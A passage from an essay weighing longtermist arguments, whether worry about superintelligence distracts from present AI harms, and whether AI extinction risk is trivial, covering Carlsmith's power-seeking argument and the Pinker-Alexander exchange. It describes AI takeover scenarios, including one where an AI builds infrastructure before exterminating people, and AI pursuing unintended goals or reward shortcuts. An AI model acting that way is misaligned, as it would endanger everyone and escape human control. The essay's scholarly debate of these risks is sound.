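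Even familiar goals can have unclear effects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) discusses an argument that faster economic growth would reduce existential risk by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. But if people's values improve over time, faster growth might bring powerful AI before the people in charge are wise enough to handle it. Greaves and Tarsney can't say which effect is larger.

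The effects of most attempts to improve the far future fade, but AI might be an exception. Reformers have been trying to improve morals and governments for thousands of years, and Greaves and Tarsney observe that nothing clearly makes such improvements last. Extinction does last, and the rule of a superintelligence might too. If we can influence which regime takes hold, the results may last as long as the regime does.

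That deals with the worry that our effects on the future will fade, but those effects could still be harmful. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to make an AI obey its owner. This would help prevent an AI takeover, but it would also help a dictator who wanted an obedient successor. If $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a terrible regime and half that chance of causing one, the spending still looks excellent on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. But if we can't tell which chance is larger, multiplying by 10^24 gives an enormous number without showing whether it is a benefit or a harm.

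The case also depends on AI being dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. Doubts about the arguments for that risk therefore also cast doubt on longtermism, and they make spending on poverty or global health relatively more attractive. Greaves and MacAskill would answer that someone would have to be very sceptical to favour mosquito nets. That person might have to expect only 10^14 future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion would reduce that chance by only 0.001% in relative terms. They find this combination unreasonable, though they admit that others disagree.

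AI is probably a partial exception. We have little idea what kind of government would be best for the year 12,000, but we have some reason to avoid making any government impossible to remove. If people keep the power to remove a governing AI system, a later generation can usually give up that power if it proves unnecessary, but a generation that has lost it can't easily get it back.

### A duty to help, or a duty to do the most good?

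Even if the far future matters most to the value of our options, Greaves and MacAskill still need to show that we have a duty to act accordingly. They argue that when enough is at stake, ordinary freedoms give way, as in wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries and live apart from their families. They limit this principle, allowing that a parent may always save her own child and that torture may always be wrong, and they deny that the long-term good would justify atrocities.

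Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, rejects the principle in a chapter called *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*. The blog post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes her argument at length before attacking it. Unruh thinks the duty to help is itself limited, whereas the view she opposes holds that we always have a duty to do more good unless the personal sacrifice excuses us. She argues that we should help others often enough, but that we may choose whom we help and how. We have no general duty to do what is best for others, even when it would take little sacrifice. On her view, someone who teaches refugees to read every weekend does not fail in her duty just because she could do more good by studying AI safety. Helping the far future is one of many ways to do one's share.

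The post answers with a thought experiment in which a stranger is drowning and you can send a robot lifeguard to save him by pressing a button already under your finger. It would be indecent to lift your finger without pressing the button and explain that your cause is music. It might be acceptable to press a different button that supported the arts, but surely not if the first button would prevent a genocide.

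These examples make it hard to believe that we are allowed to ignore a large benefit to others when providing it requires no sacrifice. But the button is certain to work, whereas anything the parent could do for the people of 2126 would take time or money and might not help. The post also argues that good people aim higher than their duty, so they will want to choose something close to the best whether or not they have to. That may be true of people deciding where to give, but people can fall short of their moral ambitions without doing wrong.

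Mogensen raises a different doubt, based on the non-identity problem. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, improving the future without making any particular person better off may be the best thing we can do and still not be obligatory. Greaves and MacAskill object that the same reasoning would cast doubt on our duty to fight climate change, whose worst effects will mostly fall on people not yet born. Their objection is persuasive against anyone who denies all duties to future people on these grounds, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to produce the best future possible.

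### Integrity and the moral saint

Greaves and MacAskill imagine Adam, a graduate choosing between careers in development economics and AI safety. They argue that AI safety is better in expectation, and that such a choice requires comparatively minor sacrifices from most people in rich countries.

Bernard Williams would have disputed the second claim. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do it more eagerly, so the results would be better if he accepted. Williams objected that judging the choice by its results alone treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in the calculation. He thought these commitments are what George's life is about, and that asking him to drop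 them whenever the totals change attacks his integrity.

A programmer could easily face George's dilemma in AI. He might think nobody should build superintelligence, yet be able to make it slightly safer by joining a company that is building it. Adam's case is milder because he may have no objection to AI safety research. But if he has cared about poverty since he was fifteen, giving up that cause would be a greater loss to him than a difference in salary.

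In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf imagined someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. A person who spends all her time on famine relief has no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve her tennis. Wolf found such a life strangely empty and did not think we should want it for ourselves or for people we love. If far-future effects dominated every choice, a parent could not spend an evening reading to her daughter without first checking how she could use that time to help 10^24 future people.

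We could try to protect her by letting people give their own interests extra weight. According to the Global Priorities Institute, Mogensen's work on the far future shows that a reasonable amount of extra weight would make little difference. To favour ourselves over future people, we would have to count our own lives a hundred million times as much as theirs. So any limit on what morality can require has to take another form, such as a cap on total sacrifice. Most people already accept something like this about global poverty, since they think they should give something, but not 99% of their income.

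Greaves and MacAskill reply that a cap on how much sacrifice morality can demand would not excuse our present neglect of the far future, because society and most individuals in rich countries are nowhere near it. They are right about society, but someone who works two jobs and faces a rent increase may be much closer to her limit than they think most people are.

### How much would longtermism ask?

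Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of longtermism. On the minimal version, the far future makes it extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers put much more effort into reducing existential risks from technology. On the expansive version, there are many very different ways to greatly improve the far future, and far-future effects decide which option is better in nearly all our choices. This would remain true even if the world spent more than half its income on improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual argument supports only the minimal version, and that the case for the expansive one is much more speculative.

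A transport minister choosing a bus route can't give the budget to AI safety instead. The parent's breakfast seems even less relevant to the far future, but one could argue that a nutritious breakfast slightly improves her work, which slightly raises economic growth and so slightly changes the prospects of 10^30 people. Greaves and Tarsney call this reasoning "suggestive but inconclusive", since nobody knows whether such faint effects outweigh the obvious ones. It is also unclear whether more growth is good for the far future.

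They also estimate how much money longtermism could call for. They assume that the world spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk, and that an extra dollar does half as much good each time spending doubles. They apply the same rule to what people spend on themselves.

If an extra dollar for reducing risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, spending on risk reduction would have to rise tenfold, to 0.01% of world income, before an extra dollar did equal good in either use. Providing everyone with $500 a year would take about 4% of world income. The best ratio of ordinary consumption to risk reduction is therefore 400 to 1 (4% to 0.01%), so the world should spend about 0.25% of its income on reducing risk.

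If the extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the two uses become equally valuable only when risk reduction gets $2.50 for every dollar that goes to consumption. The ideal share for risk reduction is then 71%, which would leave each person about $3,570 a year. Greaves and Tarsney believe that longtermists' own estimates of this multiple range from ten or less to 10,000 or more. So people who accept the same argument could disagree about whether it calls for a small tax or a drastic cut in living standards.

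At the demanding extreme, they picture a society in which most people work on preventing catastrophes, a few grow enough rice and beans to feed everyone, and there is little money for health care and none for the arts. They think it more plausible that, after a modest amount of specialised work, the best way to reduce risk is to have good schools, a healthy economy and competent governments. People would probably rebel against the first society. Both descriptions also concern what would be best, so even if the first society were best, it wouldn't follow that anyone had a duty to live that way.

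### What the smaller claims can still justify

None of these objections implies that future people don't matter. On Curran's account, a weak complaint can't outweigh Arthur's, but it can outweigh a weaker one. If people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, a future person facing that risk has roughly as strong a complaint as someone who stands to lose $100. A rule that delayed a new AI model by a month so that outsiders could test it might cost each customer much less than that.

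Rights may give us a reason to care about people in the distant future that doesn't require adding up benefits across all of them. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future already have some rights as "expected persons". He thinks these rights are less stringent than those of people alive now, other things being equal, but that respecting them should still be a key moral priority.

The latitude Unruh describes lets people choose or decline the far future as a cause without having to prove that their choice does the most good. The friend who worries about superintelligence may give part of her charity budget to AI safety, just as another neighbour gives to the lifeboats. The parent may decide that she has nothing to spare this year.

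Companies and governments have less latitude than individuals. A legislature can spend $1 billion without anyone having to give up time with their children. A company that builds a system capable of governing people would endanger them, which is harder to excuse than failing to help. The ordinary duty not to endanger others for one's own gain would apply even if only a few thousand people ever lived under the system.

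## Does worry about superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

Suppose the parent applies for a cheaper flat, and the letting agency's software rejects her because it has confused her with someone who owes back rent. Nobody at the agency can explain or reverse the decision. If her friend brings up superintelligence that evening, she may reply that AI is already harming people and that worrying about 2126 takes time away from fixing those harms.

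Critics often make the same complaint about public debate. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. Four days later came the science writer Philip Ball (2026), with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The distraction argument runs roughly as follows:

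1. The attention and money available for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Talk of superintelligence takes some of what would otherwise go to present harms, such as biased software, lost jobs and misinformation.
3. Present harms deserve that attention and money more.
4. So people should spend less of both on superintelligence.

The first premise is hard to deny. An article in The Wire Science grants that people could in theory attend to both kinds of harm, but notes that in practice money and attention are finite. Still, we can't infer from that limit what a new concern will displace. An evening spent reading about superintelligence might replace an evening of reading about tenant-screening software, or an evening of football. It might even lead someone to read about tenant screening. The second premise therefore needs evidence, and for a long time people asserted or denied it without looking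 for any.

### Five headlines about the end of the world

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the premise on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

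One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

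Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the reading had also distracted them from present harms, they should have rated those harms lower, but they did not.

| Rating | Scale | Change in first or second experiment | Change in third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
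| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. "Could be chance" means a result did not pass the usual threshold after they corrected for this. The fall of 0.42 missed that threshold very narrowly. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, because it suggests that people who had just read about extinction thought bias and job losses mattered less. But the larger third experiment showed no such fall, and a simple average of the two results is a drop of only about 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

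Participants in the third experiment also rated AI as much more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought present harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as evidence that people are much more worried about the present. The measurements don't quite show that, since someone can think a burglary more likely than a house fire and still fear the fire more. The equal impact scores are odd, given that one of the outcomes is human extinction, but a participant who has already given mass unemployment an eight on a ten-point scale can rate extinction at most two points higher.

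Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, telling the university only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. Participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, and years of coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate every risk a ten, while editors have limited space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise chatbots, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

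### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, a writer who works in AI governance looked beyond surveys for evidence of distraction and posted the results on an online forum. Public interest in extinction by AI had jumped that spring after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the statement on extinction risk. If this interest drew attention and money away from present harms, people campaigning against those harms should have noticed in the following months.

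Most of the evidence suggested that present harms were not losing attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and lawmakers' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Campaigners against present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

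The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fitted the critics' account better, because three of its four round tables on risks covered topics related to extinction. The writer considers this weak evidence that such worries crowd out attention to present harms, since an international meeting has reason to concentrate on dangers that no country can handle alone.

The post also estimates how interest in extinction affected Google searches for fourteen people, organisations and topics connected with present harms. For ten of them, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Searches rose for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Emily Bender, a linguist critical of the AI industry, and fell for "copyright" and "AI ethics". The writer treats only copyright as a possible exception, and copyright covers much more than AI. The fall for "AI ethics" was smaller, at about a tenth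 of a standard deviation, but more awkward, because AI ethics is the field the critics want to protect.

These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both kinds of search, which the writer admits is unrealistic. The period was also short, given that foundations can take months to decide on a grant. The writer discloses being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

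A bigger difficulty is that interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT appeared. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly grants for work on present harms rise from $100 million to $120 million while grants for work on superintelligence rise from $20 million to $80 million. The share going to present harms falls from 83% to 60%, but this doesn't show whether talk of superintelligence reduced their funding. That depends on how much they would have received without it. If they would have received $110 million, the talk gained them $10 million, but if they would have received $150 million, it lost them $30 million even though no grant was cut.

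Ten American foundations have since launched a five-year, $500 million programme to give people a say in AI's future, covering work, democracy, education, security and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. This funding makes a collapse in attention to present harms hard to believe, though it doesn't settle whether worry about superintelligence draws some attention away from them either.

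### Who gains from talk of doom?

Critics often have companies and politicians in mind more than newspaper readers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published in 2026, reconstruct the argument from editorials, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

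- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate debates about policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

According to this argument, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

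Critics of the distraction argument accept that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy typically played dangers down. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. In 2024 Google took the image feature of its Gemini model offline because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's chief executive called "unacceptable". The same year, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

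Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They allow for some trade-offs, because removing biased text from training data, for example, might do little about existential risk. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the argument himself, has publicly said he was wrong. He thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, even though they rarely cooperate.

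The evidence about causes is persuasive, especially on investment. The examples from politics are weaker, because they show that politicians still deal with present harms, but those politicians could still be doing less than they otherwise would have. The governor's veto is also somewhat weaker evidence now, since California passed a law on the most advanced models a year later.

The reconstruction also ends with the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people. It leaves out a premise critics need, which is that present harms deserve the attention more. If attention is limited, a week of headlines about deepfakes also draws attention from superintelligence, but only people who already think superintelligence matters more would call those headlines a distraction.

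### Where crowding out could still happen

The critics' best remaining case begins with the difference between worrying about a problem and attending to it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the Covid pandemic to study how a sudden new threat affects worry about older ones and attention to them. They compared people's reported worries in the United States, Italy and China with the attention that people, news outlets and Twitter users gave to various threats. During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not.

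AI could follow the same pattern. Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have kept rating bias as a serious harm while the people who set agendas spent less time on it. Legislative committees have limited days for hearings, and foundations have limited money. The review of humanised chatbots cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

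American state laws are the most suggestive example. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had passed 109 AI laws that year by July. Broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, which might cover unfair tenant screening, had almost collapsed, and Colorado had greatly narrowed the law it passed in 2024. Meanwhile, rules for the most advanced models were making slow progress. California and New York had passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois lawmakers had just approved one with yearly outside audits.

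Federal pressure explains this better than crowding out does. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order that threatened states over burdensome AI laws but exempted subjects such as child safety. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure probably influenced which laws states passed. The administration has also consistently opposed state rules for advanced models, so it was not favouring those rules over laws on present harms. States passed the most new laws, fourteen, on companion chatbots, and these address present dangers such as self-harm and sexual content involving children.

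Broader counts do find that policy neglects some present harms. In April 2026 the forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on their coverage of 29 kinds of risk, and found that almost none of them addressed economic and social risks. Researchers at MIT had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American. Economic and environmental harms were among the least covered subjects, but so was the concentration of power, which is close to what people fear from a governing superintelligence. Security, privacy and transparency received far more coverage. If another concern is drawing attention from job losses, it seems more likely to be cybersecurity than the fate of humanity.

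Newspaper coverage of AI shows little sign of focusing on extinction. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms and 31% covered malicious use. About 20% covered discrimination or toxic content, and about 20% covered failures and dangers of the AI systems themselves, a category that includes both extinction and ordinary unreliability. An article could count in several categories. The sample left out much of the paywalled press, and these totals don't show whether stories about bias became rarer when extinction was in the news.

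Researchers on the two subjects mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. That could mean the fields rarely compete for the same people, or that a student who joins one is lost to the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists how funding influences this divide as an unanswered question.

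Researchers could test the critics' case more directly by repeating the Covid study with a sudden burst of interest in human extinction from AI, such as the one in spring 2023, to see whether the same committees then held fewer hearings on bias and jobs than their earlier record would predict. They could also compare foundations that began funding work on superintelligence with similar ones that did not, and trace where the new money came from. The critics would be right about a foundation that took the money from grants for tenants' rights, but wrong about one that took it from asteroid research or increased its total budget.

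An experiment on policymakers would also help. Researchers could brief half of a group of legislators' staff on superintelligence, then ask the whole group to divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI problems. Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales did not require participants to prioritize one problem over another.

### Trivial, or badly timed?

Even if these tests found that talk of superintelligence takes hearings and grants from present harms, the critics would still have to show that present harms deserve them more. Several researchers argue in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the foremost concern should be massive suffering of a kind we already know to be possible. Certainty is a good reason to act, and the software that made the parent lose her flat is a problem somebody could fix this year.

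But certainty is only one consideration. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) is a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. In it, the philosopher Huw Price defends a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Anyone who wants to dismiss a possible catastrophe therefore has to be much surer than someone who wants to keep watching for it. Price gives the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. A legislature could use this rule to decide which dangers to take seriously, but to divide its money among them, it would also have to consider how much good each dollar would do.

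Price thinks that governing AI well requires attention to both near and distant dangers, and some measures address both. If the law let people challenge an automated decision and have a human reverse it, the parent might get her flat. Such a law would also preserve a power that people would lose under permanent disempowerment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* suggests treating biased algorithms and a future loss of control as points on a single scale of how much power people have lost over what happens to them. When a measure helps with only one of these problems, someone has to choose which problem to prioritize.

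Concern about superintelligence would be badly timed if it drew attention away from present harms. A parent on the phone to her letting agency can reasonably ask a neighbour with a petition about flood defences to come back later, without implying that floods are trivial. The distraction argument is also about what to do first with limited resources. It gives no reason to think that people living under a superintelligence would matter less, or that worrying about them is silly.

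Whether it is too early to worry about superintelligence depends on when it could arrive. If it is fifty years away, a legislature may well have time to deal with tenant-screening software first. If it could arrive in 2028, waiting until bias and misinformation are solved would probably mean never dealing with superintelligence. But delaying action on tenant screening also harms the people whom the software is turning away now, so neither side can assume that only its own problem is urgent.

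The forum writer who studied searches and grants came to think that the dispute about distraction matters little, because it mostly reflects disagreement about how large the risks are. A substantial chance of catastrophe deserves some attention, even at the expense of other problems. But if we could be reasonably sure that the chance is minuscule, policymakers should give it none, even if they had unlimited time and money.

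## When is it a mistake to dismiss the concern as trivial?

How much attention superintelligence deserves depends partly on how large the danger is, and many people think there is none. They say that an AI takeover will never happen, that nobody could prevent one, that the people who warn about it have something to gain, or that the subject is science fiction. If true, these claims would prove different things, and some would prove much less than the people making them suppose.

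### Eighty million expected deaths

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a superintelligence will kill everyone now alive, about eight billion people.

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

If the odds against this are 99 to 1, the parent would be right to say that it probably won't happen, but wrong to call it trivial. She would keep her daughter home from a school trip if she heard that it had a 1% chance of killing every child on the coach.

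The chance would have to be far below 1% for improbability alone to make the danger trivial. Even at one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and at one in a hundred million it is 80. A 1% chance is also large enough to avoid the puzzles about tiny probabilities that trouble longtermists.

The danger could also drop off her list if nobody could change the 1%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up mathematical research immediately after winning a Fields Medal. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

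That figure assumes a fall of 0.1 percentage points. If the mathematicians cut a 1% risk by only a thousandth, they would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Either result would be remarkable for a small institute, but nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve even the smaller one. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more.

### "It will not happen"

Most informed people who doubt the danger from superintelligent AI are making an uncertain forecast, and they would care if it turned out wrong. *Why They Disagree* compares two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects gradual progress that gives people time to develop countermeasures. He thinks personal AI assistants would block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail, and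 that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. They disagree about causes and predictions, and evidence could change either man's mind.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted the predictions. In remarks that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with broad approval, he complained that people who fear AI "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning", adding one dubious assumption after another. This is a reasonable complaint, because doubts multiply along a chain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, for example, has six links. By 2070:

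1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until all of humanity has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

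The chance of the conclusion depends on how likely each link is, given the links before it. These figures are invented, and they assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, which Carlsmith's argument does not require:

| Chance of each link | Chance of all six | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 2.1 billion |
| 50% | 1.6% | 125 million |
| 20% | 0.0064% | 512,000 |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

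Someone who gives each link in the chain a 50% chance should expect no catastrophe but still take the subject seriously. To consider the concern close to trivial, a sceptic has to think nearly every link is very unlikely. That is hard to argue for the link about incentives, since several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence now. The chain also describes only one route to catastrophe, and gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI seeking power.

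### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Pinker rejects most AI doom scenarios, but he does not treat AI safety as a silly subject. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", a scenario in which an AI eventually kills everybody, challenged him to a public debate. Alexander was annoyed by Pinker's posts about people who fear AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September because such debates reward clever put-downs and end in an audience vote. He still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns people's bodies into paperclips, but he distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. According to the letter's subtitle, the dangers of AI are real.

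He first argues that the forecast rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. He thinks people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

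In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability.

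Aaronson also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two men took part in an email debate about whether larger language models would overcome GPT-3's failures. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and his own side by its abilities. One blunder was failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker had also said in 2023 that he doubted AI would improve exponentially.

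Pinker's poor record is a reason to trust his next forecast less, but it doesn't refute his account of intelligence. On the nature of intelligence, Alexander cites what psychologists call *g*, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Successive AI models show a similar pattern too, since those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

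This evidence does not establish that a single quantity underlies AI skills, because each generation of models has had more computing power and data, which could improve many separate skills at once. But Alexander's argument works just as well if the skills are separate, as long as they all keep improving, because many mechanisms together could still amount to a superintelligence.

Pinker's point about observation and experiment is stronger. A machine that reasons brilliantly still has to wait for the results of a drug trial. This limits how fast it could learn, and perhaps how quickly it could take over. But it doesn't show that people would stay in charge, because no government has ever needed to know everything to rule. Hanania argues in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is right, a system far cleverer than people might be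 only modestly more powerful than they are. That would lower the odds of a takeover, though nobody can say by how much.

### Goals, chips and electricity

Pinker replied on 23 November with a very long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Four days later, Robbins (2026) published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange written in Rand's voice. Despite the jokes, it is a useful guide to where Alexander and Pinker differ.

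Alexander and Pinker differ partly over goals. Alexander thinks a machine can end up with goals that its builders never intended, because it may draw the wrong lesson from its training or find a shortcut to reward. Pinker has long questioned whether intelligence brings any wish to dominate. These positions are partly compatible, since a machine with no natural appetite for power could still pursue it to achieve some other badly chosen goal. It is harder to say whether it would pursue power far enough to threaten everyone.

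They also disagree about how dependent AI will remain on people. Pinker regards its need for human-supplied chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. This dependence seems to protect people from an AI that rebels tomorrow, because killing the people who run the power stations would kill the AI as well, but it offers less protection from an AI that waits. In the ending of "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes, the AI spends months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before exterminating people. That scenario answers the objection about electricity, even if one finds it far-fetched. The protection could also disappear without violence if companies gradually automate the power stations to save money.

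Robbins says that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, although Alexander foresees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if safety research fails. They disagree about how likely one outcome is, and neither would gain anything by calling the subject trivial.

### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker reports in his essay that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker says this would make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such odds as "moods with decimal points".

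Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Several writers objected. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The article also restates Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", less than half the time, which shows how easily such estimates get distorted. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

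The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains why estimates of extinction are worse than most forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, tests experts by having them predict a measurable outcome by a deadline, then checking whether it happened, but nobody could check a forecast of human extinction that came true. Tetlock is now involved in a project asking AI forecasters about smaller disasters as well, such as AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can check those forecasts, and the results may be informative about the larger risks.

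The same AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. It is unclear how far to trust them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this performance declines on unusual ones. These are the less alarming forecasts, but even a 1% chance by 2050, a fifth of their upper limit, would mean about eight million expected deaths.

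Pinker is right that no one can justify a precise probability. But a person who calls the danger negligible is also making an estimate, with no better data. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 5% or 25%, finding the scenario implausible isn't enough to show that it is one in a million.

People can invent endless catastrophes, so sceptics don't have to estimate the odds before ignoring one that has no evidence behind it. But companies are trying to build superintelligent AI, and some of their own researchers say it may be lethal. This is poor evidence for a 10% chance of catastrophe, but it is enough reason not to ignore the question.

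People disagree about the exact probability, but anything from 0.1% to one in three gives between eight million and 2.7 billion expected deaths, and no figure in that range is trivial. The exact probability matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rank this danger above malaria or climate change, so Pinker's objection is strongest against people who use a precise figure to do so.

Harford also worries that even an accurate number can leave out what matters. He recalls a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown that people would want that computing power in laptops and game consoles. A single figure for "doom" likewise leaves out whether people would die, live comfortably but powerless, or lose control so slowly that no year stands out.

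### "Nothing can be done"

This reply concedes that the danger may be real. If it is correct, the concern is a low priority for action, which might settle the matter for most people, but the stakes are no smaller. If astronomers found an asteroid that nobody could deflect, the parent would have good reason to be distressed even though there would be no reason to join a campaign about it.

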